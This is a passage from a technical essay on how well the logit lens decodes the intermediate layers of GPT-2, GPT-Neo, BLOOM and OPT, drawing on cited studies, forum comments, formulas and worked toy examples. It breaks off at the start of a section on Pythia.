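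An earlier experiment isolates the effect of the training task. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same six-layer architecture on the same text, from the same initial weights, for three tasks: predicting the next token, restoring masked tokens, and translation. They then estimated how much information the state at each layer contains about the token at that position. They collected the states for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped them into 10,000 clusters, and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token, which is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the token.

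In the next-token model, information about the input token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. In the masked model, information about the input token fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. The translation encoder lost much less of it, presumably because the decoder still needs information about the words it is translating. Voita and colleagues found the same patterns with other random initialisations and dataset sizes, so how much information about the input token survives seems to depend on the training task.

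The results for their masked model don't necessarily conflict with the BERT results. Most input tokens could be recovered even from BERT-base's middle layers, but 80% accuracy leaves room for a dip, and the mutual information estimate covers only frequent tokens in a much smaller model. For GPT-2, the relevant result is that the next-token model lost information about its input gradually, whereas the 2020 post claimed that the loss is immediate.

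### The claim that GPT-2 discards its input

Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, applying the lens to an embedding gives almost exactly the input token. The toy model with the four-token vocabulary behaves the same way. For the input "cat", the lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.87 at the embedding and 0.077 after the first layer.

nostalgebraist had expected GPT-2 to change slowly, with early layers that read like the input, late layers that read like the output, and a gradual flip in between. Skip connections encourage this, and so does weight decay, a common part of training that penalises the squares of the weights and so favours many small changes over a few large ones. But the readouts of the early layers almost never looked like the input, and *interpreting GPT* concludes that GPT-2 does not keep its inputs around. This pattern is not universal among next-token models, since in BLOOM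 and OPT the lens often repeats the input token.

The main evidence came from plots of KL divergence from the final output. The divergence was far above 30, the top of the colour scale, for the embeddings and much lower after the first layer. nostalgebraist took this to show that a single layer is enough to make the state look more like the output, 47 layers later, than like the input.

The size of the drop is less informative than it looks. A readout that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would contain no information, but its divergence from any output could be at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. The embedding's divergence is far higher because its readout gives almost all the probability to the input token and next to none to the tokens that the model ends up favouring, and the formula for KL divergence divides by those tiny probabilities. The first layer could therefore reduce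 the divergence from above 30 to 10.8 just by shifting probability from the input token to the other tokens, without contributing anything towards the right answer.

KL divergence is not a distance, so these plots also don't show how far layer 1 is from the embedding. Gurkenglas suggested that most layers might be close to both the input and the output, and proposed measuring from the input instead.

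### Measuring from the input

nostalgebraist did so in an addendum. The input readout puts nearly all its probability on one token, *t*, so only one term of the KL sum matters:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{input}}\,\|\,q_\ell)\approx-\ln q_\ell(t) .$$

The new plots therefore show, in effect, how improbable each layer's readout makes the input token. nostalgebraist also plotted that token's rank.

The jump after the first layer remained but was far smaller, and no cell reached 30. The input token's rank also worsened quickly, but it often stayed in the hundreds or thousands rather than the tens of thousands. nostalgebraist wrote that this resolved some of the mystery. A rank of 1,000 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, so even by the lens's own measure, "discarded" is too strong a word for what happens to many input tokens.

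However, a rank in the hundreds doesn't prove that the model is preserving the token, since common tokens such as commas tend to rank well anyway. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in the smallest GPT-2, notes that most words become more likely to appear again once they have appeared in a text. Even a less common input word could therefore rank fairly well as a prediction of what comes next. A lens readout can't distinguish a record of the input from a prediction that it will recur.

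### "Plasma" and the rarity explanation

The claim that GPT-2 discards its input was especially puzzling for the word "plasma". GPT-2 correctly repeats the word from the first sentence, so it must have kept some record of it, yet "plasma" becomes the top prediction only in the last layers. nostalgebraist first described the model as scrambling the repeated pattern and then recovering it later by some other route.

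In the addendum, nostalgebraist looked at the position where "plasma" first occurs and found the token remarkably well preserved through the later layers. This suggests a simpler account, in which the word remains available at its own position and attention retrieves it for use at later positions. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens because later layers could hardly reconstruct them from the surrounding guesses.

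Voita and colleagues had already found something similar in their small next-token model. Frequent tokens changed more than rare ones between neighbouring layers, although the difference shrank towards the top layers. Rare tokens also had more influence on the states at other positions. The researchers suspected that overfitting caused the most extreme cases, which disappeared when they replaced a tenth of the input tokens with random ones during training.

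But rarity did not explain all of nostalgebraist's own examples. In the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, the tokens "G" and "PT" were not well preserved, even though the model had no earlier mention of "GPT" in the passage to rely on. The first three commas in the passage also followed very different paths. Their overall frequency can't explain this, since they are the same token, but how surprising each one was in context might. Testing that would require comparing, over many tokens, the probability GPT-2 gave each token beforehand with how well the token was preserved, and the post has only a few passages. nostalgebraist also called the sense of scale behind these judgements a "wild guess".

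The post considers another way the input could survive. The model might store "plasma" as the kind of word that comes after "plasma", so that a guess about the next token also records the current one. nostalgebraist doubted this because GPT-2's layers don't share weights, so each would have to learn the correspondence between words and their likely successors separately. If it were true, the earliest readouts should also look like guesses made from one word without context, but they are often nonsense such as "Garland".

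A commenter compared the "plasma" example with the masked models that Voita and colleagues had studied, in which the input token's identity fades and then returns, and asked whether a large enough next-token model might do the same. In a masked model, this happens at the token's own position, whereas "plasma" persists where it first occurs and later appears at another position, where it was never the input. Its late rise there is therefore no evidence that GPT-2 forgets a token and recalls it.

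### The first layer as part of the embedding

Another commenter didn't find the jump surprising. In their view, the embedding is already a prediction of the next token, but necessarily a poor one because it is based on a single word, and the prediction changes a great deal once the first layer brings in hundreds of words of context.

The first half of this reply is right, and tied embeddings make the problem worse. With no layers, and ignoring normalisation, the score for one token following another would be the dot product of their embeddings, which is the same in either order. "York" would get the same score after "New" as "New" would after "York". *Copy Suppression* cites an earlier proof that a model with tied embeddings and no layers cannot perfectly reproduce how often one token follows another. It also mentions that the dot product of a token's embedding with itself tends to be large,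 which pushes the model towards repeating the current token. Some early layer has to counteract this.

It is less clear that context causes the jump. Evidence from the smallest GPT-2 suggests that much of the change comes from the first feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Earlier research had found that when a later component depends on which token is at a position, this network's output often matters more than the embedding itself. *Copy Suppression* therefore defines a token's "effective embedding" as this network's output with the preceding attention switched off, so that it depends only on the input token.

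A deletion test, which the paper credits to Ryan Greenblatt, supports this definition. The researchers ran the smallest GPT-2 on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original embedding from the hidden state just after the first feed-forward network had added its output. The average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 (perplexity 21.05 to 20.99). It should have risen if later layers relied on the original embedding, so the result shows that the other 11 layers can do without it.

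If the largest GPT-2 works the same way, the jump is mostly a change in how the token is encoded. The first layer rewrites the token in a form that the later layers can use, and the unembedding matrix, which matches the old form, can no longer decode it. This would also explain readouts like "Garland", which need not be plausible next tokens if the vector mainly encodes the current one. But the deletion test used the 12-layer model, and the post's plots come from the 48-layer one. One could check this directly by switching off attention in the first layer of the larger model and seeing how much of the jump remains.

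### Whether the input is still there

The lens can't determine how much information about the input the later layers contain, but other methods can. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for almost all possible weights, two different prompts never give exactly the same hidden state at their last token. Ordinary training preserves this property. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets all of the proof's technical conditions.

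Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm that recovers the input text from the hidden states at every position of one chosen layer. Starting at the first position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces a state that matches the observed one. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, the algorithm recovered every token from the smallest GPT-2's states. It uses gradients to choose promising candidates and took 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took over an hour.

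So GPT-2 does not destroy its input. This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because the algorithm succeeds if the states for two tokens differ at all, and it can use the whole model to check its guesses. A later layer receives only the state and has to extract what it needs in one step.

One of the first commenters on the 2020 post, evhub, had suggested a test closer to that situation, training a linear model to reconstruct the input token from each layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a test on more recent models. The probes identified the token easily in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and then got worse again near the end. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which covers BERT and newer next-token models, likewise found that a word's identity is easy to read in early layers and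 harder to read in later ones. In the middle layers, its probes still identified the word's base form with an accuracy of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Neither result fits a sudden loss after the first layer, although models other than GPT-2 may treat their inputs differently.

A probe can also pick up information that the model itself never uses. *Copy Suppression* presents evidence that the smallest GPT-2 does use the input token's identity. When earlier layers favour a word that has already occurred, an attention head in the second-last layer attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the score of "love". To find the earlier word, the head has to recognise it from a hidden state that has passed through ten layers.

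A test of what the head recognises there used the state that each position would have if it could attend only to itself and to the start-of-text token. The head's input from that position was then reduced to its component in the direction of this state. In the cases where the head was most useful, its attention to the word averaged 0.21 before the change and fell by a median of 0.06. Most of what the head responds to at that depth therefore depends on the input token alone. With the effective embedding in place of this state, the median fall was 0.09, so the layers after the first seem to keep changing how GPT-2 stores the token.

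## GPT-Neo: unreadable until the last layers

GPT-Neo was the first model family on which the logit lens clearly failed. EleutherAI released it in early 2021, in sizes from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, as an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Its design is close to GPT-2's, with pre-LN layers, tied embeddings and the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The derivation of the lens therefore applies to GPT-Neo too, yet the readouts were mostly gibberish.

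### The 2021 notebook

nostalgebraist's second notebook, *logit lens on non-gpt2 models + extensions*, tried the lens on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL, a model that Salesforce had released in 2019. A note of 17 May 2021 at the top of *interpreting GPT* announces it and adds that a variant of the readout "dramatically helps" with some models. It doesn't name those models or describe how the plain lens did on them.

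Belrose and colleagues cite the notebook for the finding that the lens fails to extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family. In a November 2022 forum comment, interpretability researcher Aryaman Arora wrote that the lens was decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes but basically useless on GPT-Neo, where it returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last. He added that the larger GPT-Neo models did a little better, with some partly readable layers.

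The logit lens also gives nonsense for GPT-2 in places, such as "Garland" in the very early layers, but sensible guesses soon replace it. In the smallest GPT-Neo, if Arora's description is right, sensible guesses appear only at the output itself, where the lens necessarily matches the model's prediction. A plot of these guesses would therefore add nothing to what the model's ordinary output already shows.

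### Keeping the last layer

The variant that helped puts the model's last layer back into the readout. In the notation used earlier, with $F_L$ for everything that the last layer computes and adds, Belrose and colleagues write it as

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}\big(h_\ell+F_L(h_\ell)\big)\,W_U .$$

The plain lens sets all the later updates to zero. The extended lens sets all but one of them to zero, so the hidden state skips from layer $\ell$ straight to the entrance of the last layer. There it goes through the following steps:

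1. The last layer normalises the hidden states from layer $\ell$, with its own learned scaling, and its attention heads collect information from this position and earlier ones.
2. The layer adds the result to the hidden state.
3. The feed-forward network takes a normalised copy of the sum and computes a further update for each position separately, which the layer also adds.
4. The final normalisation and the unembedding matrix turn the total into logits, as in the plain lens.

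The extended lens can repair a readout in several ways. If the last layer adds nearly the same vector to every input, the extended lens restores that vector, which the unembedding matrix may depend on. If the layer translates the hidden state into coordinates that the matrix can read, the extended lens applies that translation too. The layer's attention heads may also retrieve earlier words that the hidden state at this position did not contain.

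These possibilities have very different implications for what layer $\ell$ "knew", and the toy model with the four-token vocabulary shows the danger. Its state after layer 1 is (1, 0, 2), for which the plain lens puts "ran" first and "sat" last, with a probability of 0.007. The last layer's update is (0, 3, 0). Adding it gives (1, 3, 2), which normalises to exactly the same vector as the model's real final state, so the extended lens gives "sat" a probability of 0.847. A plot would show the prediction as settled from layer 1, although the last layer supplied all the evidence for it. (The toy update is a fixed vector. A real layer would compute a different update from a different input, and it has never received a layer 1 state in training, so its response could also be meaningless.)

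The guaranteed match with the model's output also moves one layer earlier. When $\ell$ is the second-last layer, the extended formula is the model's normal computation, so a perfect readout there is no evidence that the method works.

The software package *transformer utils*, which plots the logit lens, lets users include the model's whole last layer in the lens or only that layer's feed-forward network. Its documentation recommends such options especially for GPT-Neo. Including only the feed-forward network makes the result easier to interpret because that network cannot bring in information from other positions, although it can still add a great deal of its own.

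### How far the repair helped

Opinions of the repair differ. The note on the original post is enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, took the notebook to mean that the lens works on GPT-Neo once it includes the final layer. He found this plausible because the first feed-forward network in GPT-2 acts almost as part of the embedding, so the last layer in GPT-Neo might act as part of the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues, however, call the extension "only partially successful".

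One example is a plot for GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, on an excerpt from the abstract of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Even when the logit lens kept the model's last layer, its top-1 tokens made no sense before layer 21, about two thirds of the way up. The tuned lens gave interpretable predictions at those layers on the same text.

One excerpt is not enough to show that layer 21 is the boundary for other texts. This excerpt, a 2017 abstract, may well have been in GPT-Neo's training data, and a model that has memorised a passage could reach its final predictions unusually early. Memorisation would affect the tuned lens plot more than the comparison between the lenses, because both read the same hidden states. Over a large corpus, the tuned lens also had much lower perplexity, including on the GPT-Neo models. Both lenses used the last layer in this test, so the tuned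 lens's advantage did not come from using more of the model.

The middle layers of GPT-Neo therefore hold usable predictions that the logit lens misses. In 2022, Arora had heard from discussions on EleutherAI's chat server that probes recovered very good predictions from the middle of the larger models, but he had not looked into it himself.

Halawi and colleagues could not apply their test of prompts with wrong worked examples to GPT-Neo because its logit lens readouts were so poor. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on the 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameter models, using SICK, a dataset about how the meanings of two sentences are related. With wrong examples in the prompt, accuracy peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the final layer. Someone using only the logit lens could easily have concluded that GPT-Neo's early layers held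 no better answers than its final layer.

### Measuring the bias

Belrose and colleagues also measured the bias of GPT-Neo-2.7B's readouts, their tendency to give some tokens too much or too little probability on average. They average the readout's probability for each token over all positions in a corpus, which gives one distribution $\bar q_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. They average the model's final output in the same way to get $\bar p$. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages, in bits:

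$$\text{bias}_\ell=D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\bar q_\ell) .$$

A readout can have low bias and still be badly wrong at every position. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, a comma and "dog", and the corpus has two positions. The model's final output gives the comma a probability of 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the other, so its average is 0.5. A readout that gives the comma 0.02 at both positions has a bias of 1.84 bits. A readout that swaps the model's two probabilities has a bias of zero, because its average is also 0.5.

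High bias guarantees a poor readout. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between two averages is never greater than the average of the divergences. The bias is therefore a lower limit on the average divergence between the readout and the final output. In the example with 0.02, the average divergence is 2.37 bits, of which the bias accounts for 1.84.

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and the bias persisted until the end of the network. Keeping the last layer did not remove it. With a bias this large, the readout typically gives tokens drawn at the frequencies the model itself predicts between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of the right average probability. The tuned lens had far less bias on the same model.

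For comparison, the paper gives the bias of Pythia 160M's final output relative to that of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size, as 0.0068 bits. This is about what one would get if the smaller model's average probabilities were typically off by 10%. The contrast is striking but a little unfair to the logit lens, because training pushes every language model's output towards the right token frequencies, so two models trained on the same text should agree on them closely. GPT-Neo's training does not push layer 10 to give the right frequencies when one decodes it as though it were layer 32. The tuned lens is the more relevant comparison, although it is also trained directly to match the final output.

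The measurement covers only one model, and it shows how large the bias is but not what causes it. A few favoured tokens could produce a bias of this size, and so could small errors spread over much of the vocabulary.

### Why the trajectory is not a changing belief

A bias this large is why Belrose and colleagues reject the idea that a column of a lens plot shows a rational agent revising its belief. Their argument rests on a basic fact about probability. Suppose an agent gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and is about to learn which of several possible facts $e$ is true. Then

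$$P(v)=\sum_e P(e)\,P(v\mid e) .$$

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities the agent could end up with, weighted by how likely each is. Today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. The agent can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction, because then it should have moved already.

The lens violates this condition. Suppose that, averaged over a corpus, the readout at layer 10 gives the comma a probability of 1% and the final output gives it 5%. Anyone who knows these two figures can predict, before seeing the text, that the comma's probability will probably rise between layer 10 and the output. They could also profit from bets priced at layer 10's probabilities. A ticket that pays one dollar when the next token is a comma would cost one cent on average. If the model's final averages match real text, the ticket is worth five cents on average,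 so a buyer who takes one at every position gains an average of four cents per ticket. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the expected profit is unbounded, since the buyer can repeat the bet for as long as there is text.

The whole passage is available from the start and later layers only process it further, so a rule about learning facts may be the wrong standard. But the betting version of the argument doesn't depend on why the probabilities change. A forecaster who always starts with too low a probability for commas, and corrects it after more thought, loses money to anyone who has noticed the habit. Such a forecaster could easily start with a better figure.

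The systematic error may come from how the lens reads the middle layers, in which case GPT-Neo need not assign commas a low probability at any stage. Despite the bias, a token that ranks unusually high at one position, compared with its average rank at the same layer, may still reflect something in the text. But a token's rise from layer to layer mixes that signal with a drift that happens on any text, and a reader can't separate the two from a single plot.

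Removing the bias would not be enough to make the trajectory a belief either. In the two-token example, the readout that reversed the model's preferences had no bias, yet someone who could see the text could still have exploited it very easily.

### The offset in the embeddings

In the same 2022 discussion, Arora and Nanda found that the embedding matrix of the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters, is unusual. The evidence comes from forum comments, not a paper, but the figures are consistent with one another and anyone can repeat the measurements on the public weights.

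Arora compared the embeddings of different tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average over pairs was 0.960, compared with 0.225 for the smallest GPT-2. Nanda at first found this hard to believe, and suggested that the embeddings must share a constant offset, a large vector that is part of every token's embedding. When he checked, the embeddings had an average length of 11.4, and their mean had a length of 11. He measured an average similarity of 0.93, which fell to 0.0024 after he subtracted the mean from every embedding.

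Each embedding is the sum $m+s_v$ of the mean $m$ and a part $s_v$ specific to token $v$. Since the specific parts average to zero, the average dot product over pairs is the squared length of $m$. If all the embeddings are about equally long, the average cosine similarity should be near $11^2/11.4^2$, or 0.93, which is what Nanda measured. Arora's slightly higher value might come from a different choice of tokens. The specific parts have a typical length of $\sqrt{11.4^2-11^2}$, or about 3, so the part that distinguishes one token from another is much smaller than the part all tokens share.

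The drop to 0.0024 follows almost automatically from subtracting the mean, because positive and negative similarities then nearly cancel. Nanda also reported that the average size of the similarities, ignoring their signs, was 0.18. Random vectors with 768 entries, as many as this model's embeddings have, would give about 0.03. The specific parts therefore still have a good deal of structure, as one would hope for vectors that represent words.

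Arora pointed out a consequence for the readout. In GPT-2, multiplying a token's embedding by the unembedding matrix nearly always returns the same token. In GPT-Neo, he said, it always returns the token with the longest embedding. The decomposition shows why this could happen. For an input token $t$, the score of an output token $v$ is

$$(m+s_t)\cdot(m+s_v)=\underbrace{(m+s_t)\cdot m}_{\text{same for every } v}+\underbrace{m\cdot s_v}_{\text{ignores the input}}+\underbrace{s_t\cdot s_v}_{\text{compares the two}} .$$

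The softmax cancels the first term, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An offset in the output matrix alone would therefore be harmless. The problem comes from the offset in the vector being decoded, which produces the middle term and so favours the same output tokens whatever the input. The last term favours the input token by about $3^2=9$ points. But $m$ has length 11, so another token can make up those 9 points if its embedding extends only about 0.8 further in the direction of $m$. A few tokens that extend furthest in that direction can have the highest logit for nearly every input.

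This calculation leaves out the final normalisation, which the real lens applies. The normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries within one vector, whereas $m$ is the mean of the embeddings across the vocabulary. The subtraction therefore removes $m$ only if all the entries of $m$ are equal. The learned scaling $\gamma$ that follows could shrink or enlarge the offset, depending on its values.

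The bias measurement detects faults such as a fixed preference for certain tokens. But the two findings come from different depths and from different models in the family, one with 125 million parameters and the other with 2.7 billion. The offset would affect a readout at layer 10 only if it persisted through ten layers of updates, any of which could cancel it. Arora and Nanda measured only the embeddings, so their figures don't show whether the middle layers are unreadable because of the offset or because GPT-Neo was trained without dropout, which Arora also mentioned, or whether either contributes at all.

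## BLOOM and OPT: a readout that repeats the input

In GPT-Neo, the logit lens mostly returned tokens that made no sense. In BLOOM and OPT, two model families from 2022, it can return sensible words that only repeat the input. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the smallest models in the two families, the top-1 token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

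The evidence for this problem is one plot for each model, with no count of how often it occurs over a corpus, so "often" describes what the plots look like. In the BLOOM plot, at least, the lens gives the input token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

### What a reader would see

The table below is an invented example of such a plot for an imaginary 12-layer model given the input "The old ship sailed into harbour". Each column is headed by an input token and shows the top-1 tokens at that position.

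| Layer | The | old | ship | sailed | into |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (output) | first | man | was | into | the |
| 10 | same | man | is | from | the |
| 8 | The | old | ship | sailed | the |
| 5 | The | old | ship | sailed | into |
| 2 | The | old | ship | sailed | into |

The rows for layers 2 and 5 repeat the input sentence. Each readout counts as a prediction of the next token, so all five at layer 2 are wrong. Someone who compares them with the current token instead would conclude that the model had predicted everything correctly by layer 2 and then got worse. The only correct prediction in the table is "into" after "sailed", and it appears only at the output.

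The top-1 token doesn't show the probabilities of the tokens below it. The model could therefore be working on its real prediction before layer 8 while "ship" is still the top token, so the plot doesn't establish that the model predicts a second "ship" until then. In the toy model with four tokens, the first hidden state for "cat" is (2, 0, 0), and the lens gives "cat" a probability of 0.87 and "sat" 0.013. If the first layer then adds (0, 1, 0), "cat" still leads with 0.72, so the plot looks the same, but the probability of "sat" has risen fivefold to 0.062.

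Removing the input token from each readout would show which tokens rank next, but it would hide genuine repetitions, such as "had had". The next tokens might also be variants of the input token, such as its plural or capitalised form, because related words tend to have similar embeddings.

### How the fault affects the usual measures

Repetition can make a layer's perplexity very high even if the layer contains a good prediction. Suppose that a readout gives the input token a probability of $r$ at every position and divides the remaining $1-r$ exactly as the model's final output would. As long as the text never repeats a token immediately, the true next token gets $1-r$ times the probability it should have, and so

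$$\text{perplexity of the readout}=\frac{\text{perplexity of the model}}{1-r} .$$

With $r$ at 0.99, the readout's perplexity is 100 times the model's, even though its predictions match the model's once the input token is set aside. Real middle layers are unlikely to match the model this closely. But the example shows that high perplexity in BLOOM isn't enough to conclude that a layer contains no information about the next token.

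The measure of bias that Belrose and colleagues applied to GPT-Neo would hardly detect a readout that repeats its input. It compares each token's average probability in the readout with its average probability in the final output. If the readout always repeats its input, each token's average probability equals its frequency in the text. A well-trained model's final output has nearly the same averages, because the tokens it has to predict are the same text shifted by one place. The bias would therefore be close to zero, even though the readout was wrong at almost every position.

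For the same reason, adding a constant vector to the hidden state can't repair the readout. A vector that lowers the score of "ship" at the position of "ship" would also lower it after "The old", where "ship" is the right answer. The correction has to depend on the token at each position, and the tuned lens's trained matrix makes this possible.

The frequency of the top-1 tokens may help to distinguish repetition from gibberish. If a lens repeats its input, its top-1 tokens should be about as common as the words of the text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which doesn't cover BLOOM or OPT, found instead that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominated the early readouts of the plain logit lens. The paper attributes this to the lens failing to decode early layers and to the size of this group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a more or less arbitrary readout would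 usually fall in it. This looks much more like GPT-Neo's failure than BLOOM's.

### BLOOM's design

BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM in several sizes, the largest with 176 billion parameters. It is a decoder-only transformer, like GPT-2, but its training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. According to *BLOOM+1* (2022), a study of adding languages to BLOOM, BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 tokens, about five times as many as GPT-2's 50,257. A readout that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its model's vocabulary size, so similar perplexities in the two models don't mean that their readouts are equally good.

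The embeddings are tied, as one can work out from the model card of the largest BLOOM. *Stronger Together* (2023), a paper on ethical charters and licences, reprints the card, which lists 3,596,615,680 embedding parameters and a hidden dimension of 14,336. Dividing the two gives 250,880 rows, 200 more than the number of tokens in the tokenizer. In a standard design, each of the 70 layers has about 12 × 14,336² weights, or 172.6 billion in total. Adding one embedding matrix gives 176.2 billion, which is the size of the whole model, whereas a separate output matrix would add another 3.6 billion.

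The model's paper, *BLOOM* (2022), describes two departures from the usual architecture, one of which is its position scheme, ALiBi. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding, whereas ALiBi leaves the embedding unchanged and lowers the attention scores between tokens in proportion to their distance. The paper gives the rate for attention head $i$ of $n$ as $2^{-8i/n}$. In a model with 16 heads, the rates range from about 0.71 per token of distance to 0.004, so some heads concentrate on nearby tokens and others can attend to distant ones.

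The other departure is an extra normalisation directly after the embedding. The BLOOM team had tried it in preliminary experiments with a 104-billion-parameter model and adopted it to avoid training instabilities. They say that bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, may have made it unnecessary.

As a result, BLOOM's first hidden state depends only on the token at that position, and the lens almost has to return that token. Ignore the learned scaling and shift, and write $e_t$ for the embedding of the input token after subtracting the average of its entries, and $e_v$ for that of any candidate. Normalising gives $e_t$ a length of $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the hidden dimension, and normalising it again before the readout changes nothing. The logit of candidate $v$ is then

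$$\sqrt d\;\lVert e_v\rVert\cos(e_t,e_v) .$$

For the input token itself, the cosine is 1. A candidate with a cosine of 0.5 can win only if its embedding is more than twice as long. (In the smallest GPT-Neo, where the average cosine between embeddings was above 0.9, a slightly longer embedding could be enough.)

This explains the readout before the first layer, and much the same would happen in any model whose tied token embeddings point in sufficiently different directions. But it doesn't explain why the input token remains the top prediction through half the network. That requires the early layers' updates not to cancel the token's lead over the other candidates, which the design facts alone don't imply.

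### Does keeping the last layer help?

The extended lens, which sends the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, was an attempt to make GPT-Neo readable. Belrose and colleagues tested it more systematically on BLOOM 560M, measuring perplexity at each depth for the logit lens and the tuned lens, each with and without the last layer. For each of the other families, they used one arrangement for both lenses, keeping the last layer for GPT-Neo and leaving it out for GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B.

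The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens in both arrangements. Its advantage remained when both lenses could use the model's real last layer, so it can't come only from the trained matrix learning to imitate that layer, an explanation the GPT-2 and OPT results leave open. Belrose and colleagues therefore call the tuned lens "an independent and complementary proposal".

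The trained correction is therefore still needed even when the last layer is kept. The test doesn't show that keeping that layer is useless, because it mainly compared the two lenses. It also doesn't show how much of the repetition the last layer removes, because a readout can have poor perplexity either from repeating the input or from giving an unrelated token too much probability.

The choice of text may have favoured the tuned lens somewhat. BLOOM's validation data is not public, so Belrose and colleagues trained and tested the tuned lens on separate parts of the Pile's validation set. This let the tuned lens adapt to the kind of text in the Pile, which the logit lens can't do because it has no parameters of its own to train. The Pile is also mostly English, so the result may not hold for the many other languages in BLOOM's training data.

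Belrose and colleagues could have trained a new output matrix for each layer instead, which would also avoid the repetition. But BLOOM's vocabulary is so large that each new matrix in the 176-billion-parameter model would have 3.6 billion entries, compared with about 206 million for the tuned lens's matrix. They also found that new output matrices needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ended up with a higher (worse) perplexity.

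A second experiment supports the view that BLOOM's early layers contain more than a copy of the input. Halawi and colleagues couldn't run their test of prompts with wrong worked examples on BLOOM because its logit lens perplexities were too high. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test with the tuned lens and included BLOOM 560M. The result was similar to GPT-Neo's, and the answers decoded from BLOOM's early layers were better than the model's final answers.

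### OPT at different sizes

Meta released OPT as an open counterpart to GPT-3, in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. OPT resembles GPT-2 more closely than BLOOM does, with tied embeddings, learned position vectors and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. OPT 125M still shows the same repetition as BLOOM 560M, so the repetition doesn't require a huge multilingual vocabulary or ALiBi.

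Belrose and colleagues plotted perplexity by layer for several OPT models but singled out only OPT 125M as a failure of the logit lens. This is weak evidence that the larger models are easier to read, because they don't say so directly and the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens across the whole family. They also report repetition of the input only for OPT 125M. A larger model could have lower perplexity and still repeat its input at many positions if it did so with less confidence.

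OPT's validation data, like that of BLOOM and GPT-2, is not public, but a member of the OPT team helped the researchers train a tuned lens on it. The OPT perplexities were therefore measured on the kind of text Meta trained the models on, which is an advantage over the BLOOM and GPT-2 comparisons.

They left out OPT 350M because it is a post-LN model. A bad readout might come from the plain lens skipping normalisations rather than from how OPT stores its predictions. One could try the repair that Sandmann and colleagues used for a chess network.

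Without OPT 350M, the next larger model after OPT 125M has 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many. If repetition does fade with size, comparing the pre-LN models can't show where in that range the change happens. It also can't separate the effect of size from those of depth and hidden dimension, because all three increase together.

### GPT-2's early layers are not typical

According to *interpreting GPT*, the early layers of GPT-2 almost never look like the input. The post uses "GPT" to mean "the GPT-2/3/etc models", so its wording also covers models that nostalgebraist had not examined. OPT is a fair test of that broader claim because Meta modelled it on GPT-3. At least in OPT 125M, the lens often shows the input for more than half the layers, so the 2020 finding doesn't hold for next-token transformers in general. BLOOM and OPT are closer to the gradual change from input to output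 that nostalgebraist had originally expected.

The two small models also weaken the 2020 argument that a hidden state can't resemble the input for long because too few layers would remain to build the prediction. That argument assumes that a state resembling the input can't also predict the next token. But in BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens extracts much better predictions than the logit lens from the same hidden states, including those where the logit lens returns the input token. A state can evidently contain both a strong trace of the current token and a partial prediction of the next one.

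Whether larger BLOOM models repeat their input is an open question. Belrose and colleagues tested only the 560-million-parameter version, and the largest has about 315 times as many parameters. The OPT results suggest that the readout may improve with size, and Arora remarked that the larger GPT-Neo models were slightly more readable, but neither is evidence about BLOOM.

The ability to handle several languages does not always lead to repetition either. When Llama-2-7B, a Meta model trained mainly on English, is prompted for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", the lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers and the correct Chinese character at the last layer. The prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, so a lens that repeated the input would have shown a quotation mark.

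Answering the question about BLOOM would take little compute and no training. One could run the published models on ordinary text and measure, at each layer, the share of positions where the top-1 token equals the input token. The same measurement on the final output would show how many of these matches are genuine predictions of repeated words.

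## Pythia and GPT-NeoX: usable readings with a changing representation

EleutherAI's later Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B models fall between GPT-2 and the families on which the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues don't list them among the failures, but the plain lens predicts the next token worse than the tuned lens at every layer. One likely reason is representational drift, meaning that the way hidden states encode information changes gradually with depth, while the unembedding matrix is trained to decode only the last layer's states.

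### Models built for comparison

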